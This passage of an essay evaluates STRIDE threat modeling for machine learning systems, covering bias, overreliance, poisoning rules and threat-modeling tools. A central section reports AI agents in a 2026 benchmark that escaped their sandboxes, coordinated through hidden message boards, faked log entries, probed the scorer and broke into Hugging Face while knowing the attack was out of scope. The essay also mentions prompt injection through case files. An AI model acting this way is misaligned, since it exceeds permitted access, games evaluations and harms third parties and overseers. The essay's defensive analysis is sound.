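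Shostack considered whether distributional shift might cover bias but decided it was a poor prompt, because a model can also learn bias from representative data. For example, a company might train a résumé screener on its own past decisions, in which it interviewed 30 percent of qualified applicants with one group of names and 15 percent of equally qualified applicants with another. If the training data represents those decisions accurately and new applicants resemble the old ones, the screener learns to repeat the company's bias without any distributional shift.

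Tan and colleagues describe a failure that looks more like one of STRIDE's categories. If a government office replaces its staff with automated agents trained on the standard form of a language, people who speak only a colloquial variety may be unable to use the service, and they may be the ones who most need welfare payments. For them, the effect is much the same as denial of service, but the system is running normally and adding servers wouldn't help.

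In its 2026 guidance, Microsoft says traditional threat models often overlook the reinforcement of bias, overreliance on incorrect outputs, harm from persuasive but wrong answers, and the erosion of trust, and that teams must treat these as "first-class concerns". It tells teams to expect uneven performance across languages, dialects and cultures even when nobody intends harm. It describes three kinds of accidental misuse: overestimating what a system can do, using its answers for something it wasn't designed for, and accepting wrong answers.

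Microsoft's guidance still offers little practical help with bias. It lists six common design defenses, such as marking untrusted text and limiting an agent's access to tools, and none of them is aimed at bias. It mentions "bias detection" in a comparison of traditional and AI systems, but doesn't say which groups a team should test or how large a difference between them is acceptable. The résumé company would know from the guidance to look for bias, but not how to test for it.

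Overreliance is hard to find on a diagram because it depends on what people do with an answer. Suppose a model that advises pharmacists gets the dose wrong once in 200 answers. If the pharmacists check every answer and catch 90 percent of the errors, a wrong dose gets through once in 2,000 answers. After several months of mostly correct answers, they check only one in five. A wrong dose then gets through about once in 244 answers, about eight times as often, although the model hasn't changed.

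Microsoft says overreliance typically happens because a system's design makes errors hard to spot. The pharmacy could show the source of each dose next to the answer, which would make checking quicker. Human approval, one of Microsoft's six defenses, would help less if the approvers had already stopped checking.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of security tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI ran the agents with reduced safeguards to find out what the models could do. It put them in sandboxes without internet access and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages.

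Many of the tasks may have no solution. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI says 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Agents that were stuck found a way to leave messages for each other in the package service, which they also used to get onto the internet. By METR's count, about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. By July 11 they were running their own code on its servers. Hugging Face cut them off on July 13. It announced the break-in three days later in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but still didn't know whose agents they were.

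SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, an early account, says the model cheated by "hacking the place that held the answer key", which assumes that the agents were after the answers. METR later found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into the programs, but they had read the benchmark's paper and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

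OpenAI calls looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. But it also reports that many agents were still attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag, and this behavior fits METR's explanation better.

METR's evidence has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. METR says it can't rule out that some of the analysis was misleading, though it noticed no cases of deliberate lying.

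Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack. METR says the instructions clearly limited agents to the specified flaw, and OpenAI describes "dangerous actions that no human directed". A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But METR found that the agents recognized the attack as out of scope and joined anyway, and OpenAI quotes a few that refused because they considered it unethical.

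### Which letter an analyst would have written

For Hugging Face, the incident was an ordinary intrusion. Users upload datasets, and a program on its servers processes them. On a data-flow diagram, the upload crosses a trust boundary into a process, and the usual STRIDE table lists all six threats for a process. An analyst could have written "elevation of privilege: a malicious dataset runs code on the server" without knowing anything about agents. Information disclosure also fits, because the intruder reached internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials before it knew who was responsible.

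The question is harder for someone drawing OpenAI's evaluation in advance:

| Element | Letter | Threat an analyst might have written | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | Elevation of privilege | A program in the sandbox gains administrator rights or internet access | Agents gained both |
| Package service | Denial of service | Too many requests overload it | Agents' activity caused an outage on July 4 |
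| Files stored by the package service | Tampering | Someone plants a malicious package | Agents left each other messages |
| Record of each agent's actions | Tampering, repudiation | Someone alters the record to hide a command | Agents faked some entries in tests |
| Hugging Face | None | None, because it isn't part of the evaluation | About 700 agents joined the attack |

The most important entry is elevation of privilege against the package service. To write it, the analyst would have had to treat the agent as untrusted. STRIDE per element lists all six threats for a process such as an agent, but as threats to that process, so the natural entry is that an intruder might take control of the agent. In an isolated test with no outside users, the analyst could reasonably have judged this unlikely and stopped there. Bishop Fox's advice to treat agents as potential insider threats would have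 been more useful here than an extra STRIDE category.

OpenAI had reason before July to doubt that it ran such evaluations "in a secure environment", as a heading in its technical report puts it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using a message board, as well as instances of forbidden internet access.

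The July 4 outage is the best evidence of what the STRIDE categories can and can't address. OpenAI's security team found that agents could gain administrator rights. It blocked the known route, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the package service, which also happened to wipe the message board. Those are sensible responses to denial of service and elevation of privilege. OpenAI then resumed the tests, and by July 8 agents had found another way onto the internet and started a new board. The team had fixed the flaw it knew about without recognizing that the agents would keep looking for others.

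### Whether a security list should cover these failures

One view is that STRIDE doesn't need to cover safety or fairness, because judging bias, overreliance and side effects takes expertise in statistics, user behavior or robotics that security engineers usually lack. Marshall and colleagues took this view of membership inference when they left it to Microsoft's privacy staff. Even the Hugging Face incident isn't clear evidence against STRIDE's six categories. SANS Internet Storm Center says "there was no external adversary" but calls the escape a "classic containment failure", for which the remedies are isolation, least privilege and short-lived credentials.

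The other view is that teams treat whatever list they have as complete. If a company requires only a STRIDE analysis before launch, it's possible nobody will ask whether a résumé screener is fair, and the finished threat model will still look thorough. Shostack acknowledged that Microsoft might deal with bias elsewhere in its release process, but thought "a little redundancy could be helpful".

Kohnfelder and Garg's original definition of a threat partly supports each side. It includes events that aren't malicious, so the lack of an attacker is a poor reason to exclude a failure. But it covers only harm to the system's resources, so it leaves out harm to the rejected job applicant, the broken vase and the woman in the deepfake.

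There is little direct evidence that teams miss these harms because they rely on STRIDE. Microsoft says traditional threat models often overlook them but doesn't give an example. Tan and colleagues show that older lists neglected people outside the organization, but they don't show that the teams using those lists also neglected them.

The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence that keeping safety and security apart can cause problems. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen it weeks earlier. Having more threat categories wouldn't necessarily have brought it to their attention. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, and its new alerts go to both researchers and security engineers.

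Tan and colleagues suggest a way to connect the two kinds of work. They separate first-order risks, which come from how developers design and build a system, from second-order risks, which are the consequences in the world. If a system isn't vulnerable to a first-order risk, the team can drop the second-order risks that depend on it. For the automated welfare office, the first-order risk is that the training data covers only the standard language, and the second-order risk is that people lose access to payments. An analyst could mark the first-order risk on the training set in an ordinary data-flow diagram, and someone who knows the office's clients could assess the second-order risk.

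### A test with three questions

A team can decide whether a failure belongs in its STRIDE analysis by asking whether there is an adversary, whether the failure violates one of the six defined properties, and whether that property's usual control would help. The table applies these questions to six failures.

| Failure | Is there an adversary? | Is a defined property violated? | Would the usual control help? |
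|---|---|---|---|
| A user solves captchas with a photo service's classifier | Yes | No | No, the user has permission |
| A partner with a valid account makes deepfakes of a stranger | Yes | None of the service's own | No, the login is genuine |
| Fog makes a car's camera miss a stop sign | No | Only availability as Mauri and Damiani define it | No, the system is already running |
| A résumé screener repeats past discrimination | No | No | No |
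| A pharmacist accepts a wrong dose | No | Only availability as Mauri and Damiani define it | No, the system is already running |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Disputed | Yes, authorization | Partly |

Whether there is an adversary matters least in deciding if a failure fits STRIDE. The July 4 crash of the package service belongs under denial of service, even though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents intended it. The service became unavailable, and a limit on requests might well have prevented that. Evasion on the X-ray upload site does involve an adversary, but it fits STRIDE no better than the captchas do.

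Whether a failure violates one of STRIDE's properties depends on whose definitions the team uses. Under Mauri and Damiani's definition of availability, some safety failures do fit a STRIDE category, because a wrong dose isn't a useful output. But an analyst who filed the wrong dose under denial of service would find advice about capacity and backup servers, which wouldn't help the patient. The team can catch this mistake by asking whether the category's usual controls would help. If they wouldn't, the team should give the failure to someone who knows what would, and record who that is.

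The usual controls for authorization are only part of the defense OpenAI needs after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI has adopted those controls, which are stricter isolation and fewer permissions. It is also training models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is impossible, which permission checks cannot teach them to do. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to try to compromise its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT. That is OpenAI's own measurement, and even a reduction that large may leave some attempts that isolation has to stop when tens of thousands of agents are running at once.

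## Threat-tool templates, and whether adapted versions find more threats

Microsoft's free Threat Modeling Tool automates part of a STRIDE analysis. It takes a data-flow diagram and lists threats to the system, using rules from a file called a template. Templates could help with the problem Shostack conceded, that analysts without special training would probably miss evasion. If an expert writes the attack into a template once, the tool will list it for everyone who diagrams a system it applies to.

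### How a template works

Microsoft's *Threat modeling tool* describes three parts of a template that users can change. The first is the stencils, which are the shapes for the usual parts of a data-flow diagram. A template author can add more specific versions, such as HTTP and HTTPS data flows. HTTP should produce more threats because it isn't encrypted. Stencils also have properties for the user to fill in, such as whether a web server sanitizes its input. The second part is a set of fields attached to each threat, such as its priority or a link to documentation.

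The third part contains the threats and the rules that generate them. Each rule has an "include" and an "exclude" condition. Microsoft's example is cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run malicious code in other visitors' browsers. The tool includes this threat if data flows to a web server or web application, and excludes it if that server or application sanitizes both its input and its output.

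Microsoft explains that the threat appears only when "Input and output aren't sanitized", but the rule as written is safer because it also generates the threat when just one of them isn't sanitized.

### A rule for poisoned training data

A template author could add two stencils, "outside data source" and "training process", and write a rule like this:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Threat | Someone poisons [name of target] through [name of source] |
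| Category | Tampering |
| Include | The source is an outside data source and the target is a training process |
| Exclude | The team checks incoming records for poisoning and can also trace and remove bad ones |

Suppose a company draws its spam filter with an arrow from "users' spam reports" to "weekly retraining", which makes the include condition true. The team has set the property for checking records to "yes" and the property for tracing them to "no", so the exclude condition is false. The tool therefore adds "Someone poisons weekly retraining through users' spam reports" to the list, along with any defenses the author has suggested. If the team starts recording who sent each report and changes the second property to "yes", the tool removes the threat from the list. The system may still be vulnerable, because a check for poisoned records can easily miss some.

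The rule would also miss poisoning at most companies, because they would save the reports in a database before training on them. The diagram would then have two arrows instead of one, the first from the outside source to the database and the second from the database to the training process. Neither arrow meets the include condition, so the tool doesn't report a poisoning threat. The author could add a "contains outside data" property for databases and a second rule that uses it, but the user would have to remember to set the property.

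Microsoft's rules can also require that a flow cross a trust boundary, but that would be a mistake here. In Microsoft's oil futures example, a team that trusted the website might draw no boundary around it, and the tool would then leave out the threat.

A rule for evasion is easier to write, because it can apply to every data flow from an outsider to a deployed model. It would alert an analyst who had never heard of the attack, but it would also flag the threat on almost every diagram of a machine learning system, even where a wrong answer would do no harm.

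### Libraries for machine learning

According to Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool update release 7.1.60702.1* (2019), the open-source community contributed a set of stencils for medical devices. But a copy of Microsoft's public template repository (Microsoft, 2017), with changes up to November 2022, has no template for machine learning. It has a default template, one for the Azure cloud service and one for medical devices, none of which had changed since October 2019. Microsoft published Marshall and colleagues' list of machine learning attacks in November 2019 as a document for teams to work through in discussion, so a team that wants those attacks in the tool has to write the rules itself.

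Other tools could hold such rules too. OWASP's free Threat Dragon applies a library of rules to a diagram and sorts the results by STRIDE category. But *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) looked at five tools, including Microsoft's, and found that none focused on AI. Some let users create their own threat libraries, but none came with a taxonomy of attacks on AI.

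Their survey didn't include IriusRisk, a commercial tool that does cover machine learning. Dark Reading's *IriusRisk brings threat modeling to machine learning* lists data poisoning, input manipulation and data extraction among the risks that such threat modeling should address. The company's own page, *AI Threat Modeling*, now also promotes a way for AI agents to take part in threat modeling. Both descriptions are too general to show how good the tool's rules are.

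*STRIDE GPT* generates threats with a language model instead of fixed rules. It had reached version 0.20 by July 2026, so someone is maintaining it. A language model may identify an attack that no rule covers, but it may also produce different lists of threats for the same system.

Public machine learning templates with a visible maintainer therefore seem scarce. This scarcity matters more than it would for ordinary software, because a template library last updated in 2019 would have no entry for prompt injection.

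### Husky AI

In 2020, Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace The Red, tried the stock Microsoft tool on Husky AI, his website that uses machine learning to judge whether an uploaded picture shows a husky. The tool generated 96 threats from his diagram. He thought the list was thorough and raised issues he might have forgotten, but many were repetitive, and he says engineers commonly complain that the tool "creates too much noise".

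He also brainstormed with STRIDE, recommending at least one threat in each category for every asset. He then picked nine threats to turn into real attacks:

- three forms of evasion: trying large numbers of images until the model gets one wrong, searching for such images more cleverly, and altering existing pictures
- copying the model file, planting a backdoor in it, and denying having changed it
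- altering the stored training images
- compromising the software libraries that the system uses
- planting a backdoor in the notebook, the file of code in which he trained the model.

Rehberger doesn't say which of the nine he had to add by hand. It was most likely evasion, because the stock template has no element for a trained model. Ordinary STRIDE lists copying and altering stored files as threats to any data store, so the tool had probably listed those threats in more general terms. If so, the tool missed only one kind of machine learning attack on his list, but any visitor could attempt it and nothing on the site yet prevented it.

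His appendix files evasion under tampering, not under spoofing as in the main text.

The appendix also includes an attacker who alters the validation and test images, a threat missing from Microsoft's 2019 list. Rehberger found it by applying STRIDE's six standard categories to his assets, a year before Mauri and Damiani published a method for doing this with redefined properties. But he knew the research on attacks and had built the system himself, so his results are weak evidence of how an ordinary team would do. He also left model inversion and membership inference for later, when he might have a more complex model.

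### ThreatFinderAI

ThreatFinderAI, from the University of Zurich, comes with the machine learning library that Microsoft's tool lacks. Von der Assen and colleagues take its security properties partly from Mauri and Damiani, and describe seven steps:

1. The user names the most important asset and security property, such as the confidentiality of customer data.
2. The user draws the system, with 72 ready-made shapes for AI assets.
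3. The software extracts the assets from the drawing.
4. It looks up threats to those assets in catalogs from OWASP, MITRE and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.
5. The user goes through the suggested threats and keeps the relevant ones.
6. The software suggests defenses.
7. The user estimates how often a threat might occur and what it would cost, and the software simulates the losses 100,000 times.

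To test the tool, four experts drew up a threat model of a platform for sharing clinical data and training models on it. They found 44 threats. Seven other people then labeled the assets on a diagram of the same platform and ran the tool. Four of them, including a pharmacist with little or no understanding of AI, got all 44 threats.

*Design and Implementation of a Threat Modeling Approach for AI-based Systems* (Sharif, 2023), the bachelor's thesis behind the experiment, explains why this result was easy to achieve. The prototype linked each threat to one or more of six broad categories of asset, such as data or models. Anyone who placed any one asset from each category anywhere on the diagram, and didn't filter the results, would get all 96 threats in the database. The database already contained every threat the experts had found. Of the three participants who fell short, two left out at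 least one category and one chose filters that hid some of the threats.

Sharif also reports how much else the four successful participants got:

| Participant | Entries on the list | Entries beyond the experts' 44 | Experts' share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, data scientist | 1,668 | 1,624 | 2.6% |
| 2, data scientist | 901 | 857 | 4.9% |
| 3, software graduate | 296 | 252 | 14.9% |
| 6, pharmacist | 1,232 | 1,188 | 3.6% |

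Many of the extra entries are repeats. The database has only 96 different threats, so at least 200 of the 296 entries on the shortest list must duplicate others. Sharif acknowledges that some of the remaining threats may be real ones the experts missed, but still concludes that the false positives create "excessive work". At two minutes an entry, a user would need almost 10 hours to review the shortest list and more than 55 hours to review the longest.

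The 2024 paper omits these counts and says only that users still have to discard less relevant threats. It also says that no participant reported any knowledge of cybersecurity, whereas Sharif says participant 3 had worked in IT security. Both details matter because participant 3 produced by far the shortest of the four complete lists, which suggests that expertise still makes a difference when the software supplies the threats.

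None of the participants used ordinary STRIDE, so the experiment can't show that ThreatFinderAI finds more threats than STRIDE does. People without security training could mostly operate the tool in the experiment, but they gave it an average usability score of 62 out of 100, which Sharif grades as a D.

### Filters and later versions

Filters can make the list of threats manageable. Von der Assen and colleagues also tried the tool at a law firm that was considering a language model to draft objection letters. The tool found ten assets. The firm cared most about keeping customer information confidential. Filtering for threats to confidentiality that affect a model in use left three: customer data leaking through the prompt, sensitive data appearing in the output, and theft from the existing customer database.

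The filters may have led the team to miss an important threat. The firm gets its case files from another company, and the team set these aside because they weren't critical to the firm. But a case file could contain hidden instructions that make the model put one client's details in another client's letter. Someone checking the letter would probably notice, but knowing about the threat would have given the team a better reason to insist on that check.

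The simulated losses also call for caution. The firm estimated that it might lose customers up to five times in ten years, at a cost of 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs each time. Multiplying the midpoints of those ranges gives 750,000 francs, but the tool's middle estimate was 1.8 million.

Later work on ThreatFinderAI has not tested it against STRIDE either. *ThreatFinderAI* (von der Assen, Huertas and colleagues) demonstrates the tool on a fictitious company's customer service chatbot, with a presenter making the choices. *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach* (Wäspi, 2025) adds a version that searches OWASP's catalog for the descriptions most similar to each asset. By default it takes the two closest matches, which should produce much shorter lists. A language model then explains how each threat applies to the system and ranks them all.

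Wäspi asked four people, including a security expert and an economist, which threats mattered in two invented systems, and used the most common answers to compare settings of the new version. But they chose from his list of threats that the software should be able to recognize. As in the earlier experiment, the reference answers included only threats in the tool's library, so neither test could show which threats the library lacked.

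### What students miss with ordinary STRIDE

A long, noisy list might still be worth having if people working by hand miss most of the threats. Scandariato and colleagues found that students do. In the first two years, ten teams analyzed a newspaper's online publishing system with STRIDE per element and Microsoft's threat trees, which divide each category into specific threats. In the third year, four more teams analyzed a version with login and access controls.

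| Measure | First two years | Third year |
|---|---|---|
| Reported threats that were correct (precision) | 81% | 76% |
| Applicable threats that the team found (recall) | 36% | 31% |
| Correct threats found per hour | 1.8 | 0.5 |

In the first two years, the average team reported 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Results varied widely between teams. One found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. Teams that spent more hours didn't reliably do better, and the students didn't seem to realize how much they had missed.

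The teams made the most errors under repudiation, where they listed about as many wrong threats as right ones. Many of the wrong ones were too vague or unrealistic for the system. The teams missed the most threats under denial of service, overlooking almost three times as many as they found.

These results are a good argument for using software, because the students missed threats written in the trees they had been told to use, and a program would not skip them. However, a program would list those threats for every element, which would have meant 214 threats on average for the students' diagrams. Microsoft had already run into this problem with a prototype of its tool, which generated a very long list that users had to prune. The version that replaced it stopped generating specific threats for a time.

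The results don't show whether STRIDE's categories are complete. The researchers counted a threat as missed only if it appeared in the trees, so a team could have scored 100 percent on a machine learning system without thinking of evasion. The study also had no comparison group, which is why Scandariato and colleagues call it descriptive.

In the one before-and-after comparison, the third-year teams wrote requirements for logins and access before their STRIDE analysis and again afterwards. At first, none of them defined what it meant for a customer to be authenticated. Afterwards, they asked for passwords that are hard to guess and sessions that expire, and considered how customers could tell that the site was genuine. This suggests that STRIDE helps people notice missing requirements, but some of the improvement may have come from doing the task twice.

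### A test that would settle the matter

Researchers have compared versions of STRIDE in controlled experiments on ordinary software, and *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeats one of them. A similar experiment could compare ordinary and adapted STRIDE on machine learning systems. Neither ASTRIDE's evaluation nor the 2026 STRIDE-AI test made that comparison.

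The analysts would all work on the same systems, such as a spam filter that learns from its users, a website that reads uploaded X-rays, and an assistant with access to a mailbox. Together, these would cover poisoning, evasion, prompt injection, and ordinary threats such as stolen passwords. The ordinary threats matter because a team that spends its time looking for poisoning may have less time to look for them.

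The hardest part would be compiling the reference list of threats that the analysts ought to find. The evaluation in *Auspex* (2025), a paper on an AI assistant for threat modeling at the bank JPMorgan Chase, used eight real banking systems that the bank's experts had already analyzed, but the experts' practices varied too much for their threat models to serve as a standard. The experiment would therefore need people who favor different methods, and who don't limit themselves to any tool's library, to write its own list before any analyst starts. They could settle disputes by attacking a working copy of the system, as Rehberger set out to do with Husky AI.

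The researchers should then assign analysts at random to one of three groups. The first would use ordinary STRIDE, the second would use ordinary STRIDE with short descriptions of the known attacks on machine learning, and the third would use an adapted version with the same descriptions built into its categories. Without the second group, nobody could tell whether the new categories had helped or the analysts had just learned about the attacks.

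Each analyst should use only one method. Someone who has learned about evasion from an adapted version can't forget it before trying ordinary STRIDE.

The number of analysts depends on how much they vary. A standard rule of thumb for detecting a difference Δ between the average scores of two groups, with an 80 percent chance of success, is

number in each group ≈ 16σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. In the first two years of Scandariato and colleagues' study, the teams' recall had a standard deviation of 0.25. If the new experiment had the same spread, it would need about 44 teams in each group to detect an improvement of 15 percentage points, and about 100 to detect 10 points. ThreatFinderAI's test had seven participants.

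Reviewers who don't know which method produced a threat should decide whether it matches the reference list. They also need to judge threats that aren't on the list, because some will be real ones that its authors overlooked. Only the others count as invented. Suppose the list has 25 ordinary threats and 15 specific to machine learning, and the average results are as follows (the numbers are made up):

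| Method | Ordinary threats found | Machine learning threats found | Threats invented | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary STRIDE | 12 | 3 | 4 | 38% | 79% |
| Ordinary STRIDE with descriptions of attacks | 11 | 9 | 5 | 50% | 80% |
| Adapted STRIDE | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% | 67% |

Adapted STRIDE found more than three times as many machine learning threats as ordinary STRIDE, but the middle row shows that the improvement seems to come almost entirely from knowing about the attacks, while the new categories mainly add false alarms. A study without that row would miss this. If the adapted version had found 14 of the 15 machine learning threats without raising more false alarms, that would be good evidence for changing the categories.

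A fourth group could use a tool such as ThreatFinderAI, with the same time limit as the other groups. The reviewers should count only the threats that the analysts keep, since a tool could otherwise get a perfect recall score by listing its whole database.
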